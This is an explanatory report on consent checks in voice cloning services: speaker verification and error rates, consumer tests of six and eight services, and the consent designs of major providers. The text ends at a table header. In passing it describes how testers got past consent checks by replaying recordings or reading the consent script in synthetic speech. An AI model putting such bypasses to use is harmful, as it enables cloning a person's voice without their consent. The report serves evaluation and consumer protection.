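# How well consent checks in voice cloning services withstand simple changes to the audio

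## How voice cloning and speaker matching work

Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. Its uses include voice-over work and speech aids for people who have lost their own voice, but a convincing copy of someone's voice also helps with fraud and impersonation. Because the user who uploads a recording to a cloning service may not be the person speaking in it, some services run a consent check, meaning any step they take to try to establish that the speaker agreed. The least demanding check is self-attestation, in which the user states, often by ticking a box, that they have the right to clone the voice. A more demanding check has the speaker read a sentence aloud, and software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. Some services also keep a voice blocklist, a set of voices, usually of public figures, that they try to recognise and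 refuse to clone.

Voice comparisons and blocklists both depend on software that estimates how likely it is that two recordings come from the same person. Ordinary changes to the audio, such as background noise, compression or a shift in pitch, can change that estimate. If a change makes two recordings of the same person seem less alike, a voice comparison may block the clone, whereas a blocklist may let it through.

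### From minutes of audio to seconds

*Voice Cloning*, a survey of the field by Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), defines cloning as replicating a specific person's voice with text-to-speech software, which reads written text aloud. Such software usually works in three stages: it analyses the text, predicts the acoustic features of the speech (rhythm, intonation, timbre), and turns those features into a waveform. Cloning adds a reference recording, typically at the second stage. According to *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), the reference mainly supplies evidence of who is speaking, while the text determines how the speech should sound.

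Adding a new voice used to take tens of minutes of speech. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, reduced this to a few seconds by using two separately trained networks. The team, at Google, trained one network only to tell speakers apart, on 36 million short utterances from about 18,000 people, and another to turn text into speech, using the first network's output to set the voice. Because the first network had already learned from thousands of people how voices differ, it needed only a few seconds of speech to represent a new one. The copies resembled the target speaker but were rough by present standards, and the team concluded that nobody would confuse them with the real person.

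Much of the remaining progress came from training on more speech. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft system that represents speech as a sequence of codes and predicts each code from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts words. After training on 60,000 hours of English, it could speak in an unfamiliar voice from a three-second sample, preserving the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room. *VALL-E 2* (2024) presents a successor that its developers said reached human parity. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (January 2026) describes an openly released system trained on more than five million hours of speech. Anyone can run that model on their own hardware without going through a service, so there is no consent check.

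Listeners sometimes mistake a cloned voice for the real one. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, played three listeners a real recording and a Qwen3-TTS clone saying the same words, and asked which was real. Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from a speaker embedding alone (a list of numbers computed from the recording to represent whose voice it is) or from the audio and its transcript. Listeners chose the clone in 36% of rounds when it was made from the embedding and 27% when it was made from the audio and transcript, where guessing would give 50%. They chose clones from three other open systems in at most 9% of rounds. With only three listeners, the difference between 27% and 36% probably means little.

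More reference audio produces a closer copy. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) describe a Turkish cloning system from the company PatientDesk and measure how similar its clones are to the real speaker, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Clones made from five seconds of audio scored 0.56, and those made from 20 to 30 seconds scored between 0.64 and 0.67. A separate "professional" clone, for which the company briefly retrains part of the model on one to five minutes of speech, averaged 0.77.

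### Four questions about consent

To know whether a speaker agreed, a service must establish that someone said the right words, that this was the person whose voice the user wants to clone, that they spoke live, and that they understood what the voice was for. A recording can meet some of these conditions without the others more easily than one might expect.

A service can check the wording of a spoken consent statement by transcribing the recording with speech recognition and comparing the transcript with the expected sentence. The transcript doesn't depend on who is speaking, so a stranger who reads the statement clearly will pass this check.

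Speaker verification uses a computer to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. The words don't affect the result, so the voices would match whether the speaker was reading a consent statement or talking about the weather. A match is also not proof that the speaker is the same. In a 2010 report on biometric recognition, the US National Academies say of such a system that "it measures similarity, not identity", and describe its output as a probabilistic assessment.

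Neither technique shows that a live person was speaking. A service can ask for a challenge phrase, a sentence issued during the check that the speaker must read before it expires, which makes an old recording much less useful. This does not by itself exclude synthetic speech, and speaker verification is poorly suited to detecting it because developers judge their clones by how well they match the target speaker in verification tests. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), for instance, reports as its main result the similarity scores that three verification networks gave its output. Spoofing detection, which tries to distinguish live human speech from replayed or synthetic speech, can also be unreliable. The off-the-shelf detector that Baroudi and colleagues tried on Qwen3-TTS flagged genuine recordings at least as often as clones in seven of eight comparisons.

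Measuring the audio cannot show whether the speaker understood what they were agreeing to. The National Academies expressly exclude the "analysis of human intent" from the scope of biometrics. Someone can read the consent sentence live, in their own voice, word for word, and believe it is a microphone test. Or they may agree to the use of their voice in one audiobook and later hear it in an advertisement. A service can state the purpose in the sentence and keep the recording as evidence for a later dispute, but it still relies on the speaker having understood the sentence.

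Consent to making a voice clone also doesn't settle who may use it afterwards. In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, a US National Security Agency study, Gerstner (2026) tries to determine whether the person whose speech drives a synthetic voice is that voice's owner. Ordinary speaker embeddings were unsuitable without retraining the network, because they reflect how a voice sounds more than how the driver talks.

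### Matching two voices, step by step

Speaker verification begins with enrolment. The system turns a recording of the known speaker into a spectrogram (a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time) and passes it through a neural network, which produces the speaker embedding. In the 2018 Google system, the embedding was a list of 256 numbers. The software computed an embedding for each 0.8-second window and averaged the results, so a recording of any length gave a list of the same size. To check a new recording, the system computes its embedding in the same way and compares the two.

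The numbers have no individual meaning that a person could read off. What gives them their use is the training, in which developers adjust the network until recordings of one speaker give lists that point in nearly the same direction and recordings of different speakers give lists that point apart. Earlier embeddings lacked this explicit aim, as *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) recounts. Newer training methods have it, and this is why cosine similarity, a measure of direction, became the standard score. For two embeddings a and b, each with n numbers:

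cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, if two embeddings are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each embedding has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the bottom is 25 and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling the first embedding to (6, 8) doesn't change the similarity, because both top and bottom double. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1.

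To decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker, the system needs a similarity threshold, the score above which it treats them as a match. Thresholds do not carry over from one model to another. Saygili and colleagues use 0.45 in their consent check, while *Inquesto Score* (2026), a test protocol for automated phone agents, sets a threshold of 0.68 for a different embedding model, calibrated on the protocol's own test voices. A pair of recordings that scored 0.5 in both systems would pass only in the first. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from a similarity score without knowing the model and threshold used.

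Any threshold will make two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate is the share of different-speaker comparisons that the system wrongly judges to be the same speaker. The false rejection rate is the share of same-speaker comparisons that it wrongly judges to be different speakers. *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which for a threshold t come to this:

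FAR(t) = different-speaker pairs scoring t or more / all different-speaker pairs

FRR(t) = same-speaker pairs scoring below t / all same-speaker pairs

When the scores of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs overlap, no threshold can eliminate both false rejections and false acceptances. In an invented example, ten same-speaker pairs score 0.42, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.86, while ten different-speaker pairs score 0.58, 0.48 and eight values under 0.40. With the threshold at 0.50, the system rejects one genuine pair (0.42) and accepts one false one (0.58), so both error rates are 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 eliminates false rejections but raises false acceptances to 20%, and raising it to 0.60 does the reverse.

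The rate at which the two errors are equal, 10% here, is the equal error rate. Researchers like it because it summarizes a system in one number. The best systems now have very low equal error rates on a standard benchmark of clean speech. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) report 0.35% from four-second clips, and caution that a figure under 1% does not prove reliability outside the benchmark. A service can set its threshold above or below the point where the two error rates are equal, depending on which error it would rather make.

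### Opposite ways to fail

Which mistake is worse depends on what the service does after a match. A consent check lets the clone go ahead if the reading matches the uploaded recordings, while a blocklist stops it if the uploaded recording matches a listed voice. "Acceptance" and "rejection" describe the match, not how the service treats the user, so the blocklist column below may seem reversed at first.

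| Error in matching | Consequence in a consent check | Consequence with a voice blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance (two speakers judged to be one) | A clone goes ahead without the speaker's agreement | The service refuses a voice that is not on the list |
| False rejection (one speaker judged to be two) | The service refuses an honest user | A clone of a listed person goes ahead |

Face recognition researchers know this distinction well. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, a study of airport face matching by the US standards agency NIST, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) separate positive identification, where the person is expected to be in the database, from negative identification, where the person is presumed absent. Office door access is an example of positive identification, while casinos use negative identification to look for compulsive gamblers, and a voice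 blocklist works the same way. The acceptable rate of each type of error differs between the two uses, and the NIST team treats the acceptable rate of false matches as essentially a matter of policy.

Suppose that some change to the audio lowers every same-speaker score in the invented example by 0.15 and leaves the other scores alone. With the threshold still at 0.50, false rejections rise from one in ten to three in ten. In a consent check, three honest speakers in ten now have to try again, which is a nuisance. In a blocklist, three listed voices in ten get through, and their owners, who are not present, have no reason to know. Raising the threshold makes a consent check stricter but a blocklist laxer, so a service that uses one matching system for both needs two thresholds. A blocklist also has to compare each upload with every listed voice, so the risk of a chance match grows with the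 list.

So a change that only lowers similarity should tend to make consent checks refuse honest users and blocklists miss listed voices. This expectation comes from the arithmetic and may not hold everywhere, because developers train verification networks to disregard noise, room acoustics and compression, with varying success. When Borodin and colleagues pooled 26 degraded versions of their benchmark recordings, their model's equal error rate rose from 0.35% to 1.99%, while the rate for the model they had started from rose from 1.60% to 7.21%.

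Similar recording conditions may also raise scores. In one comparison, Saygili and colleagues found that a clone trained on 78 seconds of speech scored closer to the real speaker than a clone trained on 580 seconds. They suspect that the shorter material came from a better-matched recording session. If embeddings retain some trace of the session, two different people recorded under the same poor conditions might score as more alike than they should, and a consent check could mistake one for the other.

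An equal error rate for degraded audio is measured at the threshold where the rates of accepting impostors and rejecting honest users are equal on that audio. A working service, however, usually fixes its threshold in advance. A rise in equal error rate from 0.35% to 1.99% therefore shows that speakers became harder to tell apart, but not whether a service with a fixed threshold would have rejected more honest users or accepted more impostors. Determining that requires measuring both error rates separately, at the same threshold before and after the audio is changed.

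## The Consumer Reports test of six voice cloning services

Thresholds and error rates matter only if a service checks consent using the speaker's voice. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests consumer products, reported in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six services it examined failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required users to state that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required more, but neither check was foolproof.

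### How Consumer Reports ran the test

Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, wrote the assessment. Justin Brookman, the organization's director of technology policy, described the work to a US Senate subcommittee two months later. According to *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), the researchers picked companies that offered cloning free or at low cost and had different safeguards against misuse. Because they chose for variety, "four of six" can't be used to estimate how many services on the market lack a consent check.

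The researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice at each service, using publicly available audio. They also read the companies' privacy policies and sent the companies questions, but some never replied. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, which summarises the study, lists the small sample and the reliance on companies' own answers among the study's limitations.

Consumer Reports counted a measure as a safeguard only if it was technical and either confirmed the speaker's consent or restricted users to cloning their own voices. Self-attestation did not count because it does neither. An audiobook producer could clone the voice of an actor who has agreed on a service that confirms consent, but not on one that restricts users to their own voices.

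### Results for each service

The account requirements below come from Brookman's testimony, and the prices from NBC Miami, which carried NBC News' report on the test.

| Service | Consent check | What the customer had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | Payment of $5 |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Name, email address or both |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Name, email address or both |
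| Speechify | Self-attestation | Name, email address or both |
| Resemble AI | Recording in real time | Payment of $1 |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Name, email address or both |

Resemble AI asked the user to record in real time instead of uploading a file. The researchers got past this rule by replay, which means playing a recording to a system that expects a live speaker. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that they did not find the resulting clone "compelling". This may be because speech loses detail when it is played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. The service still made the clone, so its poor quality does not show that the consent check worked.

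Accounts of Resemble AI's check differ. Brookman told the senators that both Resemble AI and Descript made customers speak a specific phrase, while NBC Miami and IT Brew mention this requirement only for Descript. This matters because a clip from the internet is unlikely to contain the phrase, so a service that checked for it would probably have refused the clip. The headline counts also differ. NBC reported that five of the six services had safeguards that were easy to bypass, and the fifth was Resemble AI.

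Descript asked the user to record a particular consent statement. Hardly any recordings online will contain that statement, so an impersonator usually can't just upload one. They could still use another service to clone the voice and generate the statement. NBC called Descript's safeguard "somewhat effective" and said the statement was difficult to fake any other way, whereas IT Brew reported that Consumer Reports thought the bypass would be easy. The safeguard's effectiveness depends largely on whether an impersonator can get a clone elsewhere without proving consent, which was possible at four of the other five services in this test.

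Descript's consent check was the hardest to fake, but the company asked for no more identification than Lovo or PlayHT. ElevenLabs took a payment but could not tell whether the speaker had agreed. A payment record may help investigators find a customer after a fraud, though it does not show that the person in the recording knew about the clone.

### Proof News and its eight services

Nine months earlier, the news site Proof News had run a similar test. For *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, its reporters tried to clone an identifiable person's voice with eight tools and noted any technical hurdle that might stop an average user from doing so without consent. Consumer Reports later tested five of the eight: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. The others were Veed, VoCloner and Respeecher. The results for the five shared services were much the same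 in June 2024 and March 2025. Descript required users to read a script, and the other four presented no real obstacle.

The reporters also recorded how the services worded their requests. Lovo's terms of service required written consent from every identifiable person whose voice a customer cloned, but the company did not appear to verify it. Customers could choose whether to enter contact details for the voice's owner. PlayHT, which the reporters judged the most permissive, asked users to confirm that they had "all the necessary rights or consents" and disclaimed any obligation to control what they uploaded. VoCloner's terms did not require consent, only that use be noncommercial.

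Respeecher, which sells mainly to film and game studios, was the only one of the eight that seemed to verify permission. Customers filled in a contact form stating whose voice it was and what the clone was for, and the company required a signed agreement before starting work. It also warned that a custom voice could be expensive. Anna Bulakh, its head of ethics and partnerships, told Proof News that the company had chosen to mediate cloning itself. Noise or compression in a recording doesn't affect this check because it relies on a contract, but it does depend on knowing who signed.

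Descript and Veed had the user read a script, then transcribed the reading to confirm the words. According to the reporters, this reading was also the recording to be cloned, so the services had no second recording to compare the voice with. Both services accepted a reading in synthetic speech. Proof News had therefore already seen Descript's check fail in the way Consumer Reports warned about.

### Veed's defence

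Sabba Keynejad, a co-founder of Veed, called the reporters' test "an unrealistic use case". Keynejad argued that anyone who brings a cloned voice to Veed has already done the harm at the service that made it, and gains nothing by cloning it again. Keynejad also said that other services should tighten their checks and that the industry should work together.

This argument has some merit. A fraudster who already has a convincing copy of a voice may have little use for a second one, and Veed can't add a consent check to another company's service. But the argument assumes that both copies are equally useful, and services differ in quality and in how much they let free users generate. When Proof News ran its test, Speechify limited free users to 1,000 characters at a time, and Lovo gave them lower-quality speech.

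The defence also does not account for the purpose of a consent recording. If the second service keeps the reading as evidence, a synthetic reading gives it a false record of consent, which could count against the real speaker in a dispute. This harm occurs at the second service regardless of what happened at the first.

Cooperation between companies would help only partly, because open models such as Qwen3-TTS have no consent check. Gedye told Claburn, who covered the assessment for *The Register*, that open-source software does complicate matters, but that it was still worth pressing American companies to do better.

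### The other companies' replies

ElevenLabs told Proof News that it verified voices in the professional version of its service, which cost $99 a month, using a step it called a "voice CAPTCHA". The reporters had tested the $5 version, which did not include this check. Lovo, PlayHT, Descript and Coqui AI, the company behind VoCloner, did not respond.

Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs, in its response to Consumer Reports, again listed the voice CAPTCHA, along with customer screening, the blocking of public figures' voices, and signed metadata that it was adding to its audio. Metadata can help show where a file came from only after the clone exists, and the blocking protects only public figures. None of these measures kept the researchers from cloning their colleague's voice on the product they tested.

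Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes and voice impersonation, which is hard to reconcile with a replayed recording passing its consent check. According to Claburn, several companies defended their practices when Consumer Reports sent them questions in November 2024, but only Resemble AI responded immediately when *The Register* asked for comment. BGR's *AI Voice Cloning Apps Should Terrify You* reports that some companies told Consumer Reports they watermarked their audio or used a database of deepfakes. Watermarking, like metadata, helps people recognise a clone but doesn't show that the speaker agreed to it.

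Two of the companies had also promoted uses that are hard to reconcile with their own consent rules. Gedye found that a PlayHT blog post listed pranks as a use for its voices and that Speechify suggested prank phone calls. A prank that imitates a particular person usually works only if someone doesn't know about it, and that may well include the person being imitated.

### What Consumer Reports recommended

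On consent, the assessment mainly recommended that companies confirm the speaker's agreement, for example by having users upload audio of a unique script. This resembles a challenge phrase, although Brookman's summary doesn't mention a time limit, which would leave less time to prepare a fake. A unique script would have stopped the researchers from simply uploading public audio to the four services that relied on self-attestation. It would not by itself solve the problem at Descript, whose check was vulnerable to synthetic speech. Consumer Reports took the view that "imperfect safeguards are better than none".

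Most of the other recommendations deal with misuse by people who get past a consent check or never face one. Companies should collect credit card details as well as names and email addresses, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer. They should also watermark the audio their systems produce and offer a tool that recognises it. ElevenLabs already had a recognition tool in 2024, and when Proof News tested it on an ElevenLabs clone, the tool returned 98% certainty that the audio came from the company. But a victim would need to have the recording and know which company's tool to try.

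Consumer Reports also wanted companies to block clones of influential people and to refuse text containing sexual content or phrases common in scams. Its most demanding proposal was that companies consider supervising voice cloning instead of letting customers do it alone, with a contract to settle who is liable for misuse. Respeecher already worked much like this. Supervision gives a person the chance to notice that something is wrong, but it sacrifices the speed and low price that attract many customers to automatic cloning.

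Gedye also argued that some of the products might already break consumer protection law. Consumer Reports later petitioned the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate companies with insufficient safeguards. The organisation also asked state attorneys general to investigate, according to *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*.

### No error rates

Repeating the test with other voices would not have changed the result for the four services that relied on self-attestation, because anyone could pass by ticking a box. These services ran no consent check on the recording itself, so adding noise or changing the pitch would have made no difference either.

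Resemble AI and Descript are harder to judge, because a check that analyses audio may work on some attempts and fail on others. If a service lets through one replayed recording in twenty, a tester who tries once has a 5% chance of getting past the check, and would then report the same success as a tester at a service that lets through nineteen in twenty. Ten successes in ten independent attempts would be much more informative, because they would put the true success rate above 74% with 95% confidence. Consumer Reports and Proof News looked for a check and, where they found one, tested whether it could be bypassed. They did not set out to measure how often a bypass would work.

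Neither team measured how often the checks rejected honest users. That would have required many consenting people to read the statement in their own voices, including people with strong accents, speech impairments or noisy homes. A service that relies on transcription might reject some of them because the software transcribed a word incorrectly. People who are losing their voices have an especially good reason to want a clone, and may also be among those for whom speech recognition is least accurate.

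The tests therefore provide very little evidence of how well a consent check withstands ordinary changes to the audio. The replay test at Resemble AI is the most relevant, since playing a recording through a loudspeaker into a microphone alters it. But the researchers did not vary the alteration or compare the result with a live reading, so the test does not show whether the service checked the audio for signs of replay and missed them, or did not check at all.

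### Changes since the test

PlayHT, one of the six services, has closed. Meta bought PlayAI, the company behind it, in July 2025, and PlayHT's programming interface shut down on 31 December, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a page by its competitor ElevenLabs aimed at former PlayHT customers. Users lost access to their accounts and voice clones.

In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed to ask how they were keeping scammers from exploiting their products. The committee's announcement, *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), cites an FBI figure of $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025. That figure covers all AI-related scams, so it does not show how much was lost to scams using cloned voices, or how many of those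 clones came from services with consent checks.

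## Recorded consent statements at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face

The services in the Consumer Reports test offered voice cloning to nearly anyone with an email address or a few dollars. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI instead approve customers before letting them clone a voice from a recording, and they also require a separate recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, has proposed a design in which software writes a new consent sentence each time and clones the voice from the recording of the speaker reading it.

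Recorded consent statements are older than the current cloning models. Microsoft's 2021 article on the general release of Custom Neural Voice, *Are you talking to me?*, describes voice actors acknowledging in their recording script that they understood the technology and knew about the clone. Speaker verification compared this recording with the training data before the customer could begin training. Google Cloud launched its Custom Voice product in 2022. It reviewed each customer's intended use and had the actor read a sentence that Google chose. The product needed studio-quality recordings, and Google Cloud's *Custom Voice Overview* still described the product in May 2026. Newer products need far less speech, but the consent procedures have changed little.

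### Approving the customer

Microsoft sells two main kinds of custom voice. A professional voice requires 300 to 2,000 recorded utterances, while a personal voice requires one minute of speech and, according to Microsoft, trains in less than five seconds. Customers must apply for either kind through a form, and Microsoft approves them only for certain uses. Some features are open only to "managed customers", who work with a Microsoft account team, and in July 2025 Microsoft was not accepting requests to become one. MAI-Voice-1, a newer model that can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, requires the same application and consent statement, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026).

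Google's current product, Instant Custom Voice, clones a voice from about ten seconds of audio. Barkley (2025), in *Vertex AI is now the only platform with generative media models*, announced that Google would carry out "rigorous diligence" on customers' permission to use a voice before adding them to an allowlist, but did not describe the checks. Google Cloud still restricted access in August 2026. OpenAI offers cloning from recordings only to eligible customers, who apply through its sales team and can make at most 20 such voices per organisation.

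Approval is an access control that lets the provider know who the customer is and what they plan to do, and hold them responsible. Noise in a recording can't weaken it. But approval doesn't show that any particular speaker agreed, and the approved customer may not be the one doing the cloning. Microsoft intends personal voice for businesses whose apps let users clone their own voices. It vets the business, but the users who make the recordings don't apply to Microsoft. Microsoft limits what such a user could do with a stolen voice by requiring that clones in these apps not read open-ended text and that users not be able to share the clone's speech outside the app.

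Approved customers who use personal voice to dub the speakers in a translated video don't have to send Microsoft any additional audio consent, though they must keep sole control of the clones. Microsoft separately requires custom voice customers to get the speaker's explicit written permission, under an agreement that covers how long and for what purposes they may use the voice. Collecting a recorded statement from everyone in a film would often be impractical, but without these recordings Microsoft relies on the customer to have asked the speakers for permission.

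Approval can also come after the clone exists. Microsoft's trial version, Custom Neural Voice Lite, lets anyone record 20 to 50 utterances online and train a voice to evaluate. Users need approval only to deploy the voice for business.

### What the speaker reads

Microsoft's consent statement has blanks for the speaker's first and last name and the name of a company. In the English version, the speaker says they are "aware that recordings of my voice will be used by" that company to create and use a synthetic version of their voice. Microsoft supplies the text in other languages, and the speaker must read it in the language of the training recordings.

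Google and OpenAI use a sentence with no blanks to fill in. The speaker says "I am the owner of this voice" and consents to the provider using it to create a synthetic voice model. The two English versions differ only in the company's name. Customers can't substitute their own script, according to Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* guide to Instant Custom Voice.

These differences in wording could matter if someone later disputes the clone. In Microsoft's statement, the speaker names the company that will use the voice, so a recording made for one company should not serve for another. In Google's and OpenAI's, the speaker names only the provider, so an actor who reads the sentence for an advertising agency does not identify the agency. Microsoft's wording is weaker on consent, because the speaker says only that they are aware of the plan, not that they consent to it.

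None of the three statements covers what the clone will say or how long the customer may use the clone. Microsoft leaves those terms to the written agreement and requires customers to give speakers a document explaining how synthetic voices work. The document is a sensible way to help speakers understand what they are agreeing to, though Microsoft relies on customers to pass it on.

### Checking the words and the voice

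Microsoft's customers enter the speaker's name and the company's name, and both must match the recording. Microsoft's *Consents*, a reference page for developers, lists a mismatch between the audio and the statement as a reason for a consent recording to fail. Microsoft must therefore check the words, but it doesn't explain how, or how many errors it tolerates. It also uses the recording to verify that the speaker is the person in the training data.

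OpenAI warns that any divergence from the script will cause failure. It also rejects a mismatched speaker and asks for a sample with at least five seconds of speech, not counting silence.

Google's procedure is less clear. The customer records the consent sentence and a separate reference sample, each up to ten seconds long, and sends both to Google with the text of the sentence. Google's software could compare this text with a transcript of the reading, but Google doesn't say whether it does. Google also doesn't say whether it compares the voices in the two recordings, so it is unclear from the published instructions whether a consent sentence read by a stranger would pass.

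A strict wording check can reject honest speakers when the audio is poor, because a small loss of accuracy on each word can add up over a sentence. OpenAI's English sentence has 21 words. Suppose speech recognition gets each word right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error fails the recording. A correct reading would then pass with probability 0.99²¹, or about 81%. If background noise lowered the accuracy to 97% per word, the probability would fall to 0.97²¹, or about 53%. Real systems probably do better, because errors tend to cluster and the software can take the expected sentence into account.

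The voice comparison seems to depend on recording conditions too. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* tells customers to record the statement with the same settings, environment and speaking style as the training data. A professional voice is built from the training data, so the sound of the consent recording should have little effect on the clone's quality. Matching the conditions probably makes the comparison more reliable, or at least less likely to reject the right person. Google also asks for both recordings to be made in the same environment. If an actor records the training data in a studio and the consent statement at home on a laptop, the check might mistake them for two people.

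Microsoft accepts consent recordings as MP3 files with a bit rate of at least 128 kilobits per second and a sample rate of at least 16 kHz, twice the traditional telephone rate. A file can meet these requirements and still contain a lot of noise or echo.

All three companies accept recordings that the customer made beforehand, although Microsoft also lets the speaker record in its web portal. Since the consent sentences are public and rarely change, an old recording can contain the right words. The published instructions require only a matching voice and the correct sentence. They describe no test for replayed or synthetic speech, though the companies may run one without announcing it.

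### What the companies and customers keep

OpenAI stores the consent recording under an identifier, and a customer can reuse it in further attempts to clone the same actor's voice. A copy of OpenAI's interface specification on MetaCPAN, a library of Perl software, includes a command that lets the customer delete the recording, even though the speaker may later need it as evidence against that customer. Customers can't create voices under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention option, which is for those who don't want the company to store their data.

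In Microsoft's system, a successful upload creates a consent record with the speaker's name, the company's name, the language and a status. The customer can't change either name, and the status can later change to "disabled".

Google gives the customer a "voice cloning key", a string of text that represents the voice. The customer stores the key and sends it with each request for speech. Google sets no limit on how many keys a customer may create, and several devices can use the same key at once. Google's guide describes no way to disable a key. Unless Google can do so, a speaker who withdraws consent would have to rely on everyone with a copy of the key to delete it. OpenAI keeps voices on its own systems, so it can revoke them centrally.

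### A new sentence for each clone

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate" and includes a demonstration with code others can copy. The software starts cloning only after the speaker reads aloud a sentence written for that occasion.

A language model first writes two sentences. One states that the speaker consents to the use of their voice for generating audio, and names the cloning model. The other is small talk about a random everyday topic, such as the weather or food, with a range of vowels and consonants that helps the software learn the voice. In one published example, the speaker consents to the use of a model called Chatterbox and then remarks on the smell of coffee from a nearby shop.

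The speaker reads both sentences aloud. Hugging Face recommends recording directly from a microphone and not allowing uploads, so that nobody can submit an edited version of an earlier recording. Speech recognition then transcribes the reading, and the software compares the transcript with the generated text. Hugging Face says the two must match but doesn't say how closely. If they match, the cloning model uses the recording as its voice sample, and the user can type any text for the clone to speak.

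The new sentence is the main improvement over the fixed statements, because a recording from last year won't include both the right model name and a detail such as this morning's coffee. Hugging Face sets no time limit, so the sentence is not quite a challenge phrase. Speechify's *Voice Cloning API* now describes a commercial check that also has the speaker read a challenge phrase.

With a fixed consent statement, lawyers can approve the wording once, translators can work on it carefully, and speakers can take advice before they read it. The terms of generated sentences vary slightly each time. Two of Hugging Face's three examples give consent to "use my voice", while the third covers the use of "my recorded voice", which someone might take to mean existing recordings. None of the three specifies who will use the clone or what it will say. A provider could avoid most of these problems by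 fixing the consent sentence and generating only the small talk, which would be enough to make an old recording useless.

Hugging Face concedes that the gate is "not foolproof", because someone could produce the required sentence with another text-to-speech system. It suggests that later versions might check where the audio came from, compare speaker embeddings, or use data from the moment of recording. The demonstration does none of these yet. Anyone can also modify its code, so developers can remove the gate.

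### One recording or two

The demonstration does not need speaker verification because it uses a single recording for both consent and cloning. The software clones the voice of whoever reads the consent sentence. It has no similarity score or threshold, so matching cannot produce false acceptances or false rejections.

In this design, noise can still confuse the speech recognition, so an honest speaker may have to read the statement again. But it can't make the voice in the consent recording differ from the voice in the sample, because one file serves as both. A change that makes the speaker sound less like themselves will tend to carry over into the clone, making it less useful for impersonating anyone.

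Using only the consent statement as the voice sample reduces the quality of the clone. Each of the published examples has about 30 words, which take around 12 seconds to read at 150 words a minute, and longer samples generally give closer clones. A clone based on one scripted reading may also pick up the careful tone people use when reading scripts.

The single recording doesn't protect against synthetic speech. If someone uses an existing clone to generate the consent statement, the gate produces a clone of that clone, as Descript and Veed did in the Proof News test.

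Hugging Face also describes a version in which the speaker consents to the cloning of other recordings, such as ones already online. Unlike with a single recording, one person could then read the consent sentence while the uploaded files contained someone else's voice. The service would therefore have to compare the two voices, and that comparison is sensitive to noise and compression. Microsoft's and Google's advice to record everything in the same place doesn't help with recordings that already exist.

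People who are losing their voices may want this option. Their best recordings date from before the illness, but they have to read the consent statement in their current voice, so a check that compares the two recordings could reject the person it is meant to protect. Microsoft advises customers who record people with speech disorders to make accommodations such as extra sessions and breaks. These may help someone finish the reading, but they won't make the voice sound as it did before the illness.

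Microsoft's personal voice falls between the two designs. It builds the voice profile from both the consent statement and a separate sample, so the consent recording contributes to the clone. But the sample could still contain a different voice, so Microsoft has to compare the two recordings.

### Resemble AI's published account

Resemble AI's chief executive, Ahmed (2024), writes in *Our Commitment to Consent* that the company has had a consent system from the start and does not clone voices without permission. The system compares two recordings. Ahmed says that Resemblyzer, the company's openly released speaker verification model, ensures that the person giving consent matches the voice in the dataset. Ahmed also mentions a detector for synthetic speech and Identity, a product that checks voice prints.

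"Ensures" is too strong for a technique that estimates how alike two voices are. Ahmed doesn't specify what the speaker has to say, whether software checks the words, or what similarity score counts as a match. It is also unclear whether the consent system uses the synthetic speech detector. Speaker verification alone probably wouldn't stop a replay like the one Consumer Reports later got past the company's check.

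Because the Resemblyzer model has been released, outside researchers can measure how noise or compression affects it, which they can't easily do with Microsoft's or OpenAI's matching software. To apply the results to Resemble AI's service, they would still need to know which version the service runs and what threshold it uses.

### The designs compared

The table shows how each company says its procedure handles the four questions of consent. Resemble AI's entry on live speech comes from Consumer Reports.

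| Provider | Right words? | Right person? | Speaking live? | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
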